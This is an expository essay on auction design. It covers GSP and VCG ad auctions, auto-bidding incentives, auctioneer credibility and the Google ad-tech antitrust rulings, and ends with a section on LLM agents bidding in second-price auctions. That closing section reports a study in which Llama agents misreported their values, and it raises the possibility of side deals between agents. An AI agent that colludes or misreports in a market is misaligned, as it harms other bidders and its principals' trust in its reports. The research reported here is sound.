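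In 1996, FCC rules prohibited firms that had applied for licences in the same markets from discussing their strategies, but firms still communicated through the auction itself by using coded bids. In 2015 the FCC also banned most joint bidding agreements, including the kind that DISH had disclosed. This ban is harder to enforce against secret agreements than open ones. In a second-price auction, a ring may need only one conversation, since its members have no reason to cheat afterwards.

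Statistical screening can find suspicious patterns, but it cannot establish what the bidders agreed. Cramton and Schwartz's program produced 559 candidates from round 40 onwards, most of which they rejected on closer inspection. Bajari and Yeo write that only a wiretap or other physical evidence can prove explicit collusion. Nobody knows how many rings escape detection, so nobody can calculate a success rate for screening or for bans.

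Screening may still reduce the damage by forcing colluders to be cautious. Decarolis and colleagues analysed an agency that submits only bids an outsider could not distinguish from honest competition. In the example with five advertisers, this agency could cut the second advertiser's bid only to about 2.65, not 2.30. The generalized second-price auction would then raise 86 instead of 79, the same as VCG with that agency. The search engine would still lose about a tenth of its revenue.

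## Was truthful bidding ever best in online ad auctions?

Search engines auction the advertising space on a results page each time somebody types in a query. In the mid-2000s, Google used the generalized second-price auction (GSP) for this. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) showed that advertisers in a GSP can gain by bidding less than a click is worth to them. Google's advertising materials nevertheless mentioned Vickrey, who designed a different auction in which bidders can state their full value without fear of overpaying. The materials told advertisers that Google's auction used "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory" to eliminate "that feeling that you've paid too much".

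GSP ranks ads by bid per click, and each advertiser pays the bid of the one below it. Google also weights the bids by a quality score, but this does not change the argument. With one slot, GSP is an ordinary second-price auction, so bidding truthfully is best.

Suppose instead that there are two slots, which attract 200 and 199 clicks an hour. A click is worth $10 to one advertiser, $4 to another and $2 to a third. If the other two bid honestly, the first advertiser's hourly gain depends on its bid as follows, with its gain under VCG for comparison.

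| Auction | Bids $10, gets top slot | Bids $3, gets second slot |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 200 × (10 − 4) = $1,200 | 199 × (10 − 2) = $1,592 |
| VCG | 2,000 − 402 = $1,598 | 1,990 − 398 = $1,592 |

Under GSP, the honest advertiser pays twice as much per click to get one extra click an hour. VCG charges it only for what the others lose, which is $4 for the click the second advertiser misses by being lower on the page and $398 for the 199 clicks the third misses by not being on it. If the second slot attracted only 100 clicks, honest bidding would be best under GSP too, earning $1,200 instead of $800. An advertiser under GSP therefore needs to know the click rates and the other bids to choose its own bid.

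GSP with several slots was never strategy-proof, so no premise failed here. Some people at Google knew this early on. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, recall that Google launched GSP in February 2002 and that a few months later its main architect, Eric Veach, devised a truthful auction, which Varian recognised as VCG. Yet the claim about Nobel-winning theory was still in Google's materials in June 2006. Li may be right that whoever wrote the claim made an honest mistake, but the company had the information to correct it.

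Edelman and his co-authors proved something weaker about GSP than strategy-proofness. They looked for sets of bids that could be stable once advertisers had learned one another's values, meaning that no advertiser would gain by changing a bid or by swapping bids with the advertiser one place above. One such set gives every advertiser the same slot and payment as truthful bidding under VCG, and all the others earn the search engine at least as much.

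They also analysed an ascending version of GSP, in which the price climbs and advertisers drop out one by one. In equilibrium, an advertiser with value $s$ who would get slot $i$ by leaving next drops out at

$$p = s-\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{i-1}}\,(s-b),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the number of clicks in slot $i$ and $b$ is the price at which the last advertiser left. In the example, the advertiser with a value of $4 leaves at 4 − (199/200) × (4 − 2) = $2.01. The top advertiser then pays $2.01 a click, or $402 in total, just as under VCG. So GSP can produce the same result as an honest auction, but only if the second advertiser bids about half its value. The formula is also best only for an advertiser whose rivals follow it too.

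### Bidding wars between programs

GSP was still an improvement on what came before. Overture, which later became part of Yahoo, had sold search ads since 1997 in auctions where each advertiser paid its own bid. Ostrovsky and Edelman, in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, describe the bidding cycles that resulted. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the second advertiser bids 61 cents. The first cannot profitably bid higher, so it drops to the minimum of 5 cents and takes the lower slot. The second then drops to 6 cents, and they start outbidding each other again.

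Overture supplied software that did this for advertisers. On a graph, the bids formed a sawtooth pattern. Ostrovsky and Edelman found this pattern in most periods for most of the 1,000 leading keywords they studied from June 2002 to June 2003. As a result, the advertiser who valued the top slot most might hold it only half the time.

They estimate that VCG would have raised revenue by more than 7% on keywords that averaged at least ten bidders. But on the median keyword, VCG would have earned only 68% of what Overture collected. Both estimates may be too low, because they treat an advertiser's highest bid in a week as its true value. The estimates also assume that advertisers would have bid truthfully under VCG, which the laboratory evidence on second-price auctions gives some reason to doubt.

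Under GSP, the top advertiser no longer needs to keep lowering its bid to save money, because it pays only the bid below its own. But the competition did not stop entirely. In spring 2005, Ostrovsky and Edelman recorded the top ad for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes. The median ad held the top slot for only 14 minutes on each site. The value of a click is unlikely to have changed that often, but Ostrovsky and Edelman could not see the bids, and some of the changes may have had technical causes.

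### Why VCG took so long to arrive

Google seriously considered switching to VCG in the summer of 2002. According to Varian and Harris, it decided against the change because its engineers were busy keeping up with the growth of GSP, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their usual bids. VCG never collects more than GSP from the same bids, so Google's revenue would have fallen if advertisers had been slow to adjust.

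Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005), in a working-paper version of their study, suggested that newcomers such as Microsoft could adopt VCG more easily because they had no existing advertisers to retrain. Microsoft nevertheless used GSP for search ads, while Facebook chose VCG.

Google introduced a form of VCG in late 2012 for contextual ads, which it matches to the text of a web page. By then it wanted to choose the number and size of ads as well as their order. Enlarging one very relevant ad and dropping three mediocre ones can attract more clicks, and VCG, unlike GSP, gives a price for that choice. These ads also competed in exchanges that used ordinary second-price auctions, so an advertiser who shaded its bids for GSP would have bid too little there.

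Varian and Harris describe the finished system as reasonably close to a Vickrey auction, but not a "pure" one. They add that VCG makes honesty best for advertisers but not necessarily for the publishers whose pages carry the ads. Deferred acceptance also guarantees this for only one side of the market.

### Advertisers who want clicks more than profit

These arguments assume that advertisers maximise profit. *GSP — The Cinderella of Mechanism Design* (Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh, 2017) argues that most do not. In its model, an advertiser wants as many clicks as possible at any price up to its limit, and prefers to pay less only when the number of clicks is the same. Economists call such a bidder a value maximiser.

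GSP is strategy-proof for value maximisers. The price of each slot is the lowest bid that would win it, so an honest bid gets the advertiser the highest slot it is willing to pay for. In the example, a value maximiser with a limit of $10 prefers 200 clicks at $4 to 199 at $2, and bidding $3 would get it only 199 clicks. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) also identifies GSP as the truthful ad auction for these bidders.

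VCG, however, is not strategy-proof for them. If the advertiser with a value of $4 bids more than $10 under VCG, it takes the top slot and pays $408, or $2.04 a click. Its profit falls from $398 to $392, but it gets an extra click and its average price stays well under its limit. VCG's guarantee assumes that a bidder's payoff is its value minus the price, which isn't true for these bidders. The same rules can therefore be strategy-proof for one company but not for its competitor.

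It is less certain that real advertisers are value maximisers. Wilkens and his co-authors, two of whom worked at Yahoo, point out that brand advertisers often have a budget and a mandate to reach as many people as possible, while others try a product with a small budget and spend more if the return is good enough. They also prove that even a profit-seeking advertiser will bid truthfully in GSP if it requires a high enough return. A required profit of $\gamma$ dollars per dollar spent is high enough if each slot attracts at most $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ times as many clicks as the one above.

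That condition can be demanding. With the figures Ostrovsky and Edelman used, in which the second slot attracts 77.7% as many clicks as the first, an advertiser would have to require a profit of about $3.50 on every dollar spent. With slots of 200 and 199 clicks, the required profit rises to $199 per dollar. Some advertisers with lower requirements may still bid honestly, but the theorem does not show this.

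### When software does the bidding

The result for value maximisers also assumes that advertisers treat each auction separately, which they increasingly do not. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024) describes how an advertiser now gives a program a general goal and some limits, and the program sets the individual bids. Common limits are a total budget, an average cost per sale, and a target return on spending. The advertising platform or an outside company may run the program.

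With a return target $\tau$, the program chooses purchases $x_j$, with values $v_j$ and prices $p_j$, to solve

$$\max \sum_j v_jx_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j v_jx_j \ge \tau\sum_j p_jx_j .$$

Suppose the target is 1, so total value must at least equal total spending. The program enters two second-price auctions for items worth 10 each, and the highest rival bids are 2 and 15.

| Bid in each auction | Items won | Total value | Total price | Profit |
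|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (truth) | First | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 | Both | 20 | 17 | 3 |

The program does better by bidding 16 for items worth 10. It loses 5 on the second item, but the bargain on the first keeps it within the target. Vickrey's proof rules out such a bid because it reduces profit, but this advertiser has not asked the program to maximise profit. Deng and Mao (2021) warn in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* that platforms therefore cannot directly apply the classic results for profit-maximising bidders when designing auctions for these programs.

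If truthful bidding is best for profit-seekers in these auctions, a program can do about as well as possible by bidding a fixed multiple of each of its values, here 1.6 times. The platform can allow for this, so inflated bids need not be a problem in themselves. The advertiser has more reason to care whether it should tell the program its true budget or target.

### Should advertisers report their true limits?

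A bidding program with a smaller budget can sometimes buy more. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives an example with four queries, each sold in a second-price auction. The first advertiser has a budget of 20 and the second has 49, and both want as much value as they can afford.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
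| Value to first advertiser | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to second advertiser | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If both advertisers report their true budgets, the programs can settle on bids of 0.7 times the first advertiser's values and 0.91 times the second's. The first advertiser then wins queries 1 and 2, which are worth 42.1 to it, and pays 19.11. It cannot also afford query 3.

If the first advertiser reports a budget of 10, the programs can settle on multipliers of 1 and about 0.22. Queries 3 and 4 together would cost the second advertiser 50, just over its budget, so it buys only query 4. Its program bids so little on the other three queries that the first advertiser wins them all, worth 72.1, for 10. The first advertiser gets 71% more value by reporting half its actual budget.

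The better outcome would also have been stable with the true budget of 20, so the false report helps only if it moves the programs from one stable outcome to another. Alimohammadi and colleagues use a strict test, similar to obvious strategy-proofness, in which the worst stable outcome after an honest report must be at least as good as the best one after any false report. First-price and second-price auctions both fail this test, whether advertisers report budgets or cost targets. With two advertisers, both formats can pass if the advertisers value the queries in similar proportions, which suggests there is less to gain from lying when competition is close on every query.

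*Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) compares the worst honest outcome with the worst dishonest one, and the best with the best. Second-price auctions pass both tests for cost targets, which is reassuring for an advertiser who is consistently pessimistic or optimistic. The theorems do not cover budgets. If bidding programs have to multiply all their values by one number, as many do, the proof covers only two advertisers. For larger markets, it relies on outcomes in which some programs place infinite bids on the queries they win. Such bids cost the winner nothing extra in a second-price auction, but real software is unlikely to make them.

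Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, trace how a stricter return target can bring an advertiser more value. The advertiser's bidding program lowers its bids, and two rivals' programs respond by lowering theirs. A fourth advertiser now pays less for what it wins, so its program can bid more elsewhere. This makes other items more expensive for the two rivals, and one of them gives up part of an item that the first advertiser wants.

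A report no longer affects only the auction in which it is made. Vickrey's proof compares reports while holding rival bids fixed, but here the rivals' bids change even when their targets stay the same. Each small auction may still be strategy-proof for a profit-seeker, but the whole system of auctions and programs is not strategy-proof for the advertisers.

### First-price auctions and newer designs

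Li and Tang argue that first-price auctions work better for return targets, provided every program has to bid the item's value divided by the target. Each purchase then exactly meets the reported target. An advertiser who reports a stricter target than its real one can only lose items, and one who reports a looser target pays more than it can accept. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that first-price auctions pass their strict test, for budgets as well as targets, when programs must use a single multiplier. In November 2021, Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games from second-price to first-price but left search and shopping unchanged. Li and Tang only guess at its reasons.

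Advertisers can get around the restriction on bidding by splitting a campaign. Suppose the earlier items, worth 10 each, have rival bids of 2 and 15. Under the first-price rule, an advertiser that reports its true target of 1 bids 10 on each item, so it wins the first for 10 and loses the second. If it instead sets up a separate campaign for each item, with targets of 4.9 and 0.66, it bids about 2.04 and 15.15. It then wins both items for about 17.20 and still meets its true target overall. This breaks the assumption that each player has one identity, even if the advertiser uses its own name for both campaigns.

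How much advertisers could gain from misreporting in practice is less clear. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) cites tests on real data by Conitzer and colleagues, who found that advertisers had very little incentive to misreport values or budgets in a first-price system with a single multiplier. Those tests do not show whether the same holds for return targets.

In *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, Liu, Shen and Wang (2026) handle budgets and return targets together. Their platform computes prices at which demand equals supply and divides an item between advertisers when they tie. They prove that advertisers do best by reporting both limits truthfully, and that the platform earns at least half the maximum revenue of any feasible mechanism. But they assume the platform knows what every ad slot is worth to every advertiser. A platform may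 predict well how likely an ad is to produce a sale and still know less than the advertiser about what the sale is worth.

*Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and gives exact conditions for truthful bidding when both the value and the required return are private. If the auction does not use lotteries, almost all that matters is the value divided by the required return, which is the most a bidder can pay. A bidder with a value of 10 who requires a return of 2 can pay at most 5. Truthful bidding is best if the seller runs a standard revenue-maximising auction on these limits instead of on values and adds a small increment to the winning thresholds and prices. This result covers only a single item and bidders who still want profit. It does not cover the program that uses a bargain in one auction to overpay in another.

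Comparing stable outcomes also assumes that the bidding programs reach one. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that they may not. Even two programs competing for two items in second-price auctions can behave chaotically if they adjust their bids in large enough steps, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to quite different bids later. An advertiser in such a market could not work out which target to report by comparing equilibria. However, the paper constructs these markets for its proof, and nobody has shown that real ad markets behave this way.

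Second-price auctions have a more robust guarantee about efficiency. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) cites a proof that even their worst equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible total value, measured by what advertisers are willing and able to pay. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, later work extends this bound to some bidding programs whose bids never settle. The bound limits waste across the market, but it does not make an honest target the best one for any particular advertiser.

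## What if the auctioneer departs from the stated rules?

Vickrey's proof and the later results about bidding programs assume that the auctioneer charges the price the rules prescribe. In a sealed second-price auction, the auctioneer can make more money by overstating the second-highest bid. In *Rigged Auctions?*, Andrews (2018) gives an example in which the highest bid for an ad is $60 a click and the second-highest is $45. The winner should pay $45, but if the auctioneer claims that somebody bid $55, it collects an extra $10 a click.

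The winner can't detect the lie because she sees only her own bid and the price, and the price would also have been $55 if a real rival had bid $55. The rival who bid $45 knows only that he lost. The two could uncover the lie by sharing what they know, but they are competitors and may not know who the other is.

If the auctioneer in a second-price auction always invents a bid just below the highest real one, the winner pays about what she bid, as in a first-price auction. A bidder who expects this should bid less than the item is worth to her.

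### The trilemma

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) recounts how the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li formalized this worry. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain from cheating that bidders cannot detect. A bidder cannot detect a deviation if some set of rival bids would have led an honest auctioneer to treat her the same way. Such a set of bids is called an innocent explanation, and the explanations for different bidders may contradict each other.

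Akbarpour and Li considered the sale of one item to bidders whose private values are drawn independently from the same distribution. They proved that no auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue can be sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible all at once.

1. In a strategy-proof auction, a winner's price cannot depend on her own bid, or she could sometimes gain by submitting a cheaper bid that still wins. She pays the lowest bid that would have won.
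2. To maximise revenue, the auction must sell to the highest bidder above a reserve price. The lowest winning bid therefore depends on the rivals. A winner who bid 60 might honestly owe 45 or 55.
3. In a sealed auction, she cannot see which of these prices is right, so the auctioneer can charge 55 when she owes 45.
4. The auctioneer has nothing to gain from this only if it already charges the most that her bid could justify. But that price depends on her bid, which step 1 rules out.

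*Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) explains that an auction can have any two of the three properties if it gives up the third.

| Auction, with the best reserve price | Sealed, one round | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

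A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what she bid and therefore what she owes. An ascending auction is less obviously credible, since the auctioneer could invent a rival bidder to keep the price rising. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, which makes 50 the best reserve price. One real bidder remains at a price of 60. The auctioneer can sell to her for 60 or raise the price to 70 by pretending that someone else is still bidding. She has a three-in-four chance of staying until 70, so pretending earns 52.50 on average, and the risk of losing the sale makes it better for the auctioneer to sell at 60.

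The seller could also keep all three properties by setting a fixed price, which the auctioneer cannot falsify, and accepting less revenue. With two such bidders, a fixed price of about 58 raises 38.5 on average, compared with 41.7 in the best auction.

*Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) proves that in a credible, revenue-maximising auction, a seller cannot gain on average by placing fake bids through an accomplice. A seller who already knew the bidders' values might still gain this way.

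### Four changes to Google's display auctions

This theory is unusually tempting to apply to Google because Google works for all sides of the market. Its ad server, DFP, chooses the ads on a publisher's web pages. Its exchange, AdX, auctions the space, and its buying tools, including Google Ads, bid there for advertisers. AdX ran second-price auctions for years, and litigation has since revealed several programmes that changed how those auctions worked.

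AdX had a **last look**, meaning it could see the best offer from rival exchanges before it settled its own. If a rival offered a publisher $4 and an AdX advertiser was willing to pay $6, AdX could win by paying just over $4, and the rival had no chance to respond. Advertisers on AdX still had no reason to lie about their value in any single auction, because the rival's offer acted as a reserve price that they could not influence. But the rival won only when no AdX advertiser was willing to beat its offer. If AdX's bidders knew more about the visitor, the rival would tend to win the least valuable space.

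A reserve price does not undermine strategy-proofness if a bidder cannot affect it. But Google's reserve price optimisation used buyers' earlier bids to set the minimum they would have to pay in later auctions. Texas and other states allege that Google at first hid this from buyers while still describing the auctions as second-price.

A simple model shows the effect. A buyer values each ad space at $v$ and always bids $b$. The exchange sets the buyer's reserve at a fraction $\lambda$ of that bid, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to some maximum $M$ above $v$. The buyer's average gain per auction is

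$$\frac{1}{M}\left[vb-\frac{(1+\lambda^2)\,b^2}{2}\right],\qquad\text{which is largest when}\qquad b=\frac{v}{1+\lambda^2}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the buyer should bid truthfully. If $\lambda$ is 1, it should bid half its value, as it would in a first-price auction against the same rivals. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8, so the reserve is 80% of past bids, and the buyer has a value of 10 dollars and faces rival bids of up to 20 dollars. Over 1,000 auctions, the buyer earns about 900 dollars by bidding truthfully and about 1,524 dollars by always bidding 6.10 dollars. The series is therefore not strategy-proof, even though each auction is strategy-proof on its own.

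**Dynamic revenue share.** Publishers paid AdX about a fifth of the sale price (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Under dynamic revenue share, AdX varied this fee from sale to sale to win more of them. The states allege that AdX adjusted the fee after looking at the bids.

Whether honest bidding is optimal depends on when AdX sets its fee. Suppose a publisher wants at least $8 after the fee. With a fixed fee of 20%, the only interested advertiser, who values the space at $12, pays $10 and gains $2. Now suppose AdX lowers its fee whenever a bid would otherwise fail, and charges the advertiser its own bid. The advertiser can bid $8.50, win and gain $3.50, so bidding its true value is no longer its best strategy. If AdX sets the fee before it sees any bids, the advertiser again faces a price it cannot influence.

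The Verge's *Google ad tech antitrust suit moves forward* describes Project Bernanke as a secret programme that allegedly used Google's access to data to beat competitors. The states allege that Google's buying tool withheld some of its advertisers' second-highest bids, which lowered what publishers received, and used the savings to raise its bids in other auctions.

| | Google's advertisers bid | Best outside bid | Honest result | Alleged result |
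|---|---|---|---|---|
| First auction | $10 and $8 | $5 | Publisher gets $8 | Publisher gets $5; advertiser still pays $8 |
| Second auction | $6 | $7 | Outsider wins | Google's advertiser wins; publisher gets $7 |

The figures are invented and ignore AdX's fee. Google's tool saves $3 in the first auction and can use $1 of it in the second to supplement its advertiser's $6 payment. The first winner has no reason to lie because its price does not depend on its own bid. The second winner pays what it bid, and might gain by bidding less if the tool would also top up a lower bid. The outsider should still bid truthfully if the tool doesn't react to its bid, but it loses a sale it should have won. The first publisher loses $3 even though nobody has submitted a false value to Google.

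### Findings, allegations and replies

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in Virginia that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had tied the two products together. Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) lists three auction policies among the conduct she condemned. They were last look; first look, an earlier policy that let AdX buy space before other exchanges could bid; and unified pricing, which stopped publishers from setting higher minimum prices for AdX than for its rivals.

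Google argued that tying its products together reduced spam, fraud and delays, but the judge called its justifications pretextual. She rejected the government's claim about a third market, for advertiser networks. She also wrote that a "fundamentally unfair auction process" that favoured Google's own exchange might have been a permissible design choice if Google had lacked monopoly power. Antitrust law therefore gives bidders no general right to a fair auction.

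The other programmes have a different legal status. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a decision that documents dynamic revenue share as well as first and last look, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026). Google asked a court to annul the decision in January 2026. In 2022 a New York judge, Kevin Castel, let the states proceed with claims that included Bernanke, which means only that the claims were plausible, not that the states had proved them.

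Competitors have since added allegations. Index Exchange sued Google in November 2025 and compared last look to opening the envelope with the winning bid before making an offer. It also cited Project Poirot, under which one of Google's buying tools allegedly cut its bids on rival exchanges by up to 90% while bidding in full on AdX. Google has described Poirot as a way to save advertisers money on exchanges that no longer ran true second-price auctions. Teads, which sued in August 2026, estimates that rival exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more ad spaces between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads had bid through them as its competitors do. No court has tested that estimate.

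In October 2025, Castel applied the Virginia liability finding to the private suits before him (Koenig, 2025, *Google Liable Again As DOJ's Ad Tech Win Extends To MDL*). In the separate Texas case, a judge sent a dozen states' antitrust claims and 15 states' deceptive-practice claims to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025). The deceptive-practice claims bear most directly on whether Google misdescribed its auctions. The judge later postponed the trial at Google's request, and iTiger's *US judge delays Texas antitrust trial over Google digital ads* notes that Google denied wrongdoing.

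### Raising prices in search auctions

Google could also change what advertisers paid for search ads without inventing a bid. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search text ads. He found that it had raised the price of those ads using what its employees called pricing "knobs".

One adjustment, called "squashing", raised the runner-up's quality score. In a search auction, the winner's price per click is the runner-up's bid multiplied by the runner-up's quality score and divided by the winner's quality score. If the runner-up bids $6 and the scores are 0.05 and 0.10, the winner pays $3. Raising the lower score to 0.08 raises the price to $4.80, and an advertiser who bid $10 still wins. Another adjustment sometimes swapped the top two ads at random, which gave the leading advertiser a reason to bid more to stay ahead.

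The search auction was a generalized second-price auction, which is not truthful even when its rules are followed. The findings still matter because Google could raise prices while describing the auction as a ranking by bid and quality. Mehta found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. In his 2025 remedy decision, he ordered Google to disclose material changes to these auctions.

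### Why exchanges moved to first-price auctions

Display-ad exchanges had largely abandoned second-price auctions by then. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) attributes the switch by major exchanges to a desire for transparency, since they often set reserve prices opaquely. The exchanges had few alternatives under the trilemma, because an ascending auction needs many rounds of bidding and an exchange has only milliseconds to sell an ad space before the page loads.

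In a first-price auction, a winning advertiser can check its price against its own bid. Once that bid is submitted, neither an invented second bid nor a reserve price can raise what the winner pays. But the winner cannot check how much of its money reaches the publisher, and a loser cannot check whether anyone bid more. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) also shows that no sealed auction is both credible and revenue-maximising if the seller has a private cost and can refuse to sell after seeing the bids.

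Google moved AdX to a first-price auction in 2019, a format that was easier for buyers to trust. According to PPC Land, Google promised publishers reports on all the bids for their ad space. But the same change introduced unified pricing rules, which gave publishers less control and which Brinkema later condemned.

Advertisers also lost a simple strategy, which was to bid their true value. They now have to guess how far below it they can safely bid, and many leave this to software that may belong to the company running the auction. An advertiser can confirm that it paid what the software bid, but it can't check whether a lower bid would have won.

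### Testing an auction from the outside

An auctioneer who cannot be caught in one auction may leave evidence over thousands. Advertisers can look for it by randomly lowering some of their bids. Let $W(b)$ be the number of ad spaces an advertiser wins with a bid of $b$, and $P(b)$ the total it pays. If each space is worth $v$, the gain from bidding $b$ instead of the truth is

$$G(b)=\big[vW(b)-P(b)\big]-\big[vW(v)-P(v)\big].$$

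In a strategy-proof auction, a bidder should never do better by misreporting than by bidding truthfully, except by chance. Balcan and colleagues use the same comparison to measure the most a participant can gain by misreporting.

The table shows what an advertiser should find if it values each of 1,000 spaces at $10 and tries bidding $9. As before, the highest rival bid is equally likely to be any amount up to $20. The advertiser wins 500 spaces with the honest bid of $10 and 450 with the bid of $9.

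| Auction | Profit from bidding $10 | Profit from bidding $9 | Gain from shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | $2,500 | $2,475 | −$25 |
| First-price | $0 | $450 | $450 |
| Second-price, reserve fixed at $8 | $900 | $875 | −$25 |
| Second-price, after the reserve adapts to the lower bid | $900 | $1,179 | $279 |

The test easily detects a first-price auction. It would also detect an auctioneer who kept inventing bids just below the advertiser's own, because the price would fall whenever the advertiser bid less.

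Reserve prices learned from past bids are harder to detect. Suppose the exchange sets the reserve at 80% of last month's bid, which was $10. A short experiment would miss this because both test bids would face the same $8 reserve. To discover that shading is profitable, the advertiser would have to keep bidding $9 until the reserve fell to $7.20. Ideally it would shade bids in one group of accounts and bid honestly in another, so that the honest bids did not affect the reserve for the shaded ones. An exchange that recognised the test accounts could still treat them differently.

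This test cannot detect some abuses. Invented bids that don't respond to the advertiser's own bid look like strong competition. Withholding a bid, as Google allegedly did under Bernanke, can reduce the publisher's revenue without changing what the winning advertiser pays. Publishers would need to compare their receipts with advertisers' payments to detect this. Small price increases are also hard to distinguish from noise, especially for an advertiser with few bids. The test also requires the advertiser to know what an ad space is worth to it, which many advertisers can only estimate.

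### Proofs, published code and audits

Cryptography offers a way around the trilemma. In a deferred-revelation auction, each bidder first sends a deposit and a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that nobody can open early or alter. Everyone receives all the commitments before anyone reveals a bid. The winner then pays the second-highest revealed bid or the reserve, whichever is higher.

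The deposits discourage an auctioneer from planting fake bidders and then choosing which of their bids to reveal. Suppose the real bids are 60 and 45, and the auctioneer has planted bids of 55, 65 and 75. Revealing only the 55 would raise the price by 10. But anyone who refuses to reveal a bid forfeits the deposit to the winner, so the auctioneer would lose two deposits by hiding the other two bids, and the trick loses money if each deposit is more than 5. The auctioneer could avoid forfeiting deposits by planting only the 55, but it has to choose that number before seeing the real bids, and it loses the sale if it guesses too high.

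The 2020 paper proves that such an auction can be truthful, credible and revenue-maximising in two rounds for a common class of value distributions. The proof assumes that the auctioneer cannot break the cryptography, so it does not contradict Akbarpour and Li. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, later work extends the method to some multi-item auctions and shows that it fails beyond them. A second round and a deposit would be awkward in an auction that lasts milliseconds. The method would also do little about Bernanke, because Google's buying tool allegedly changed bids before the auction began.

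Publishing the auction's code would help with a different problem, that of checking whether the auctioneer is manipulating the auction. The government asked the court to make Google release DFP's "final auction logic", the part of the ad server that decides which ad wins, under an open-source licence. AdExchanger's *How Google Stands in the DOJ's Ad Tech Antitrust Suit* says the government wanted outsiders to be able to confirm that Google was not manipulating its auctions. In its post-trial brief, Google called the plan damaging and unworkable and offered to share data instead. Rijo reports that a software expert estimated the work would take 24 months.

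Brinkema rejected the plan on 2 September 2026, along with the proposed sale of AdX. Published code would have revealed a rule such as last look, but outsiders would also have needed evidence that Google was running that code. A learned reserve price also depends on data, and the final auction logic did not cover how the buying tools handled bids.

The judge relied mainly on rules of conduct and supervision. Google must stop using first look and last look for ads on the open web, drop unified pricing and give rival ad servers real-time bids from AdX. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work. Montoya (2026) explains in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years. Montoya is sceptical because the government presented evidence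 that Google had replaced unpopular policies with new tactics that also favoured itself.

When one company runs both the auction and the bidding software, an audit is the most promising of the three remedies. An auditor can follow a bid from the advertiser to the publisher's payment and compare the code with the records of real sales. But advertisers and publishers have to trust the auditor, who needs enough access to find unannounced changes.

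The two sides still disagree about how much access the monitor should have. On 2 October 2026 they filed a draft judgment with their competing versions in brackets. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports disagreements over the monitor's authority, rights to data, deadlines, and whether the changes should apply worldwide from the start. The judge had not signed the judgment when that report appeared four days later. Google had said it would appeal against the liability ruling, and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the government had left open an appeal against the refusal to break up the business.

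## Do the guarantees hold when AI agents take part?

The bidding programs in ad auctions follow formulas, such as multiplying every value by the same number. An agent built on a large language model instead reads the rules in ordinary language, along with instructions from the person or company it acts for, and writes its bid or ranking as text. Strategy-proofness is a property of the rules, so a truthful report is still the best one, whoever submits it. But an agent may not report truthfully, and a group of agents may make side deals that the proof doesn't cover.

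### Two models in the same auction

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had three agents bid in a sealed second-price auction for an item worth 40, 65 and 90 to them. They ran the auction 30 times with each of two small Llama models. With Llama 4 Scout, the agent with the highest value bid 90 every time. With the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, that agent bid 90 only once in 30 auctions, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The agent with the highest value won all 60 auctions.

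Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the mechanism's guarantee does not automatically carry over to the agents' behaviour. But the theorem still held. If the runner-up bid about 65, every bid from 75 to 100 won the item at the same price, so the false bids did not change the agents' payoffs.

Some apparent misreports were recording errors. In a first run, Llama 4 Scout looked less truthful because the software recorded the first number in its answer instead of the last, and the first number was sometimes part of its reasoning. The researchers corrected this and ran the auctions again.

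### Does it matter if a bid is only close to the true value?

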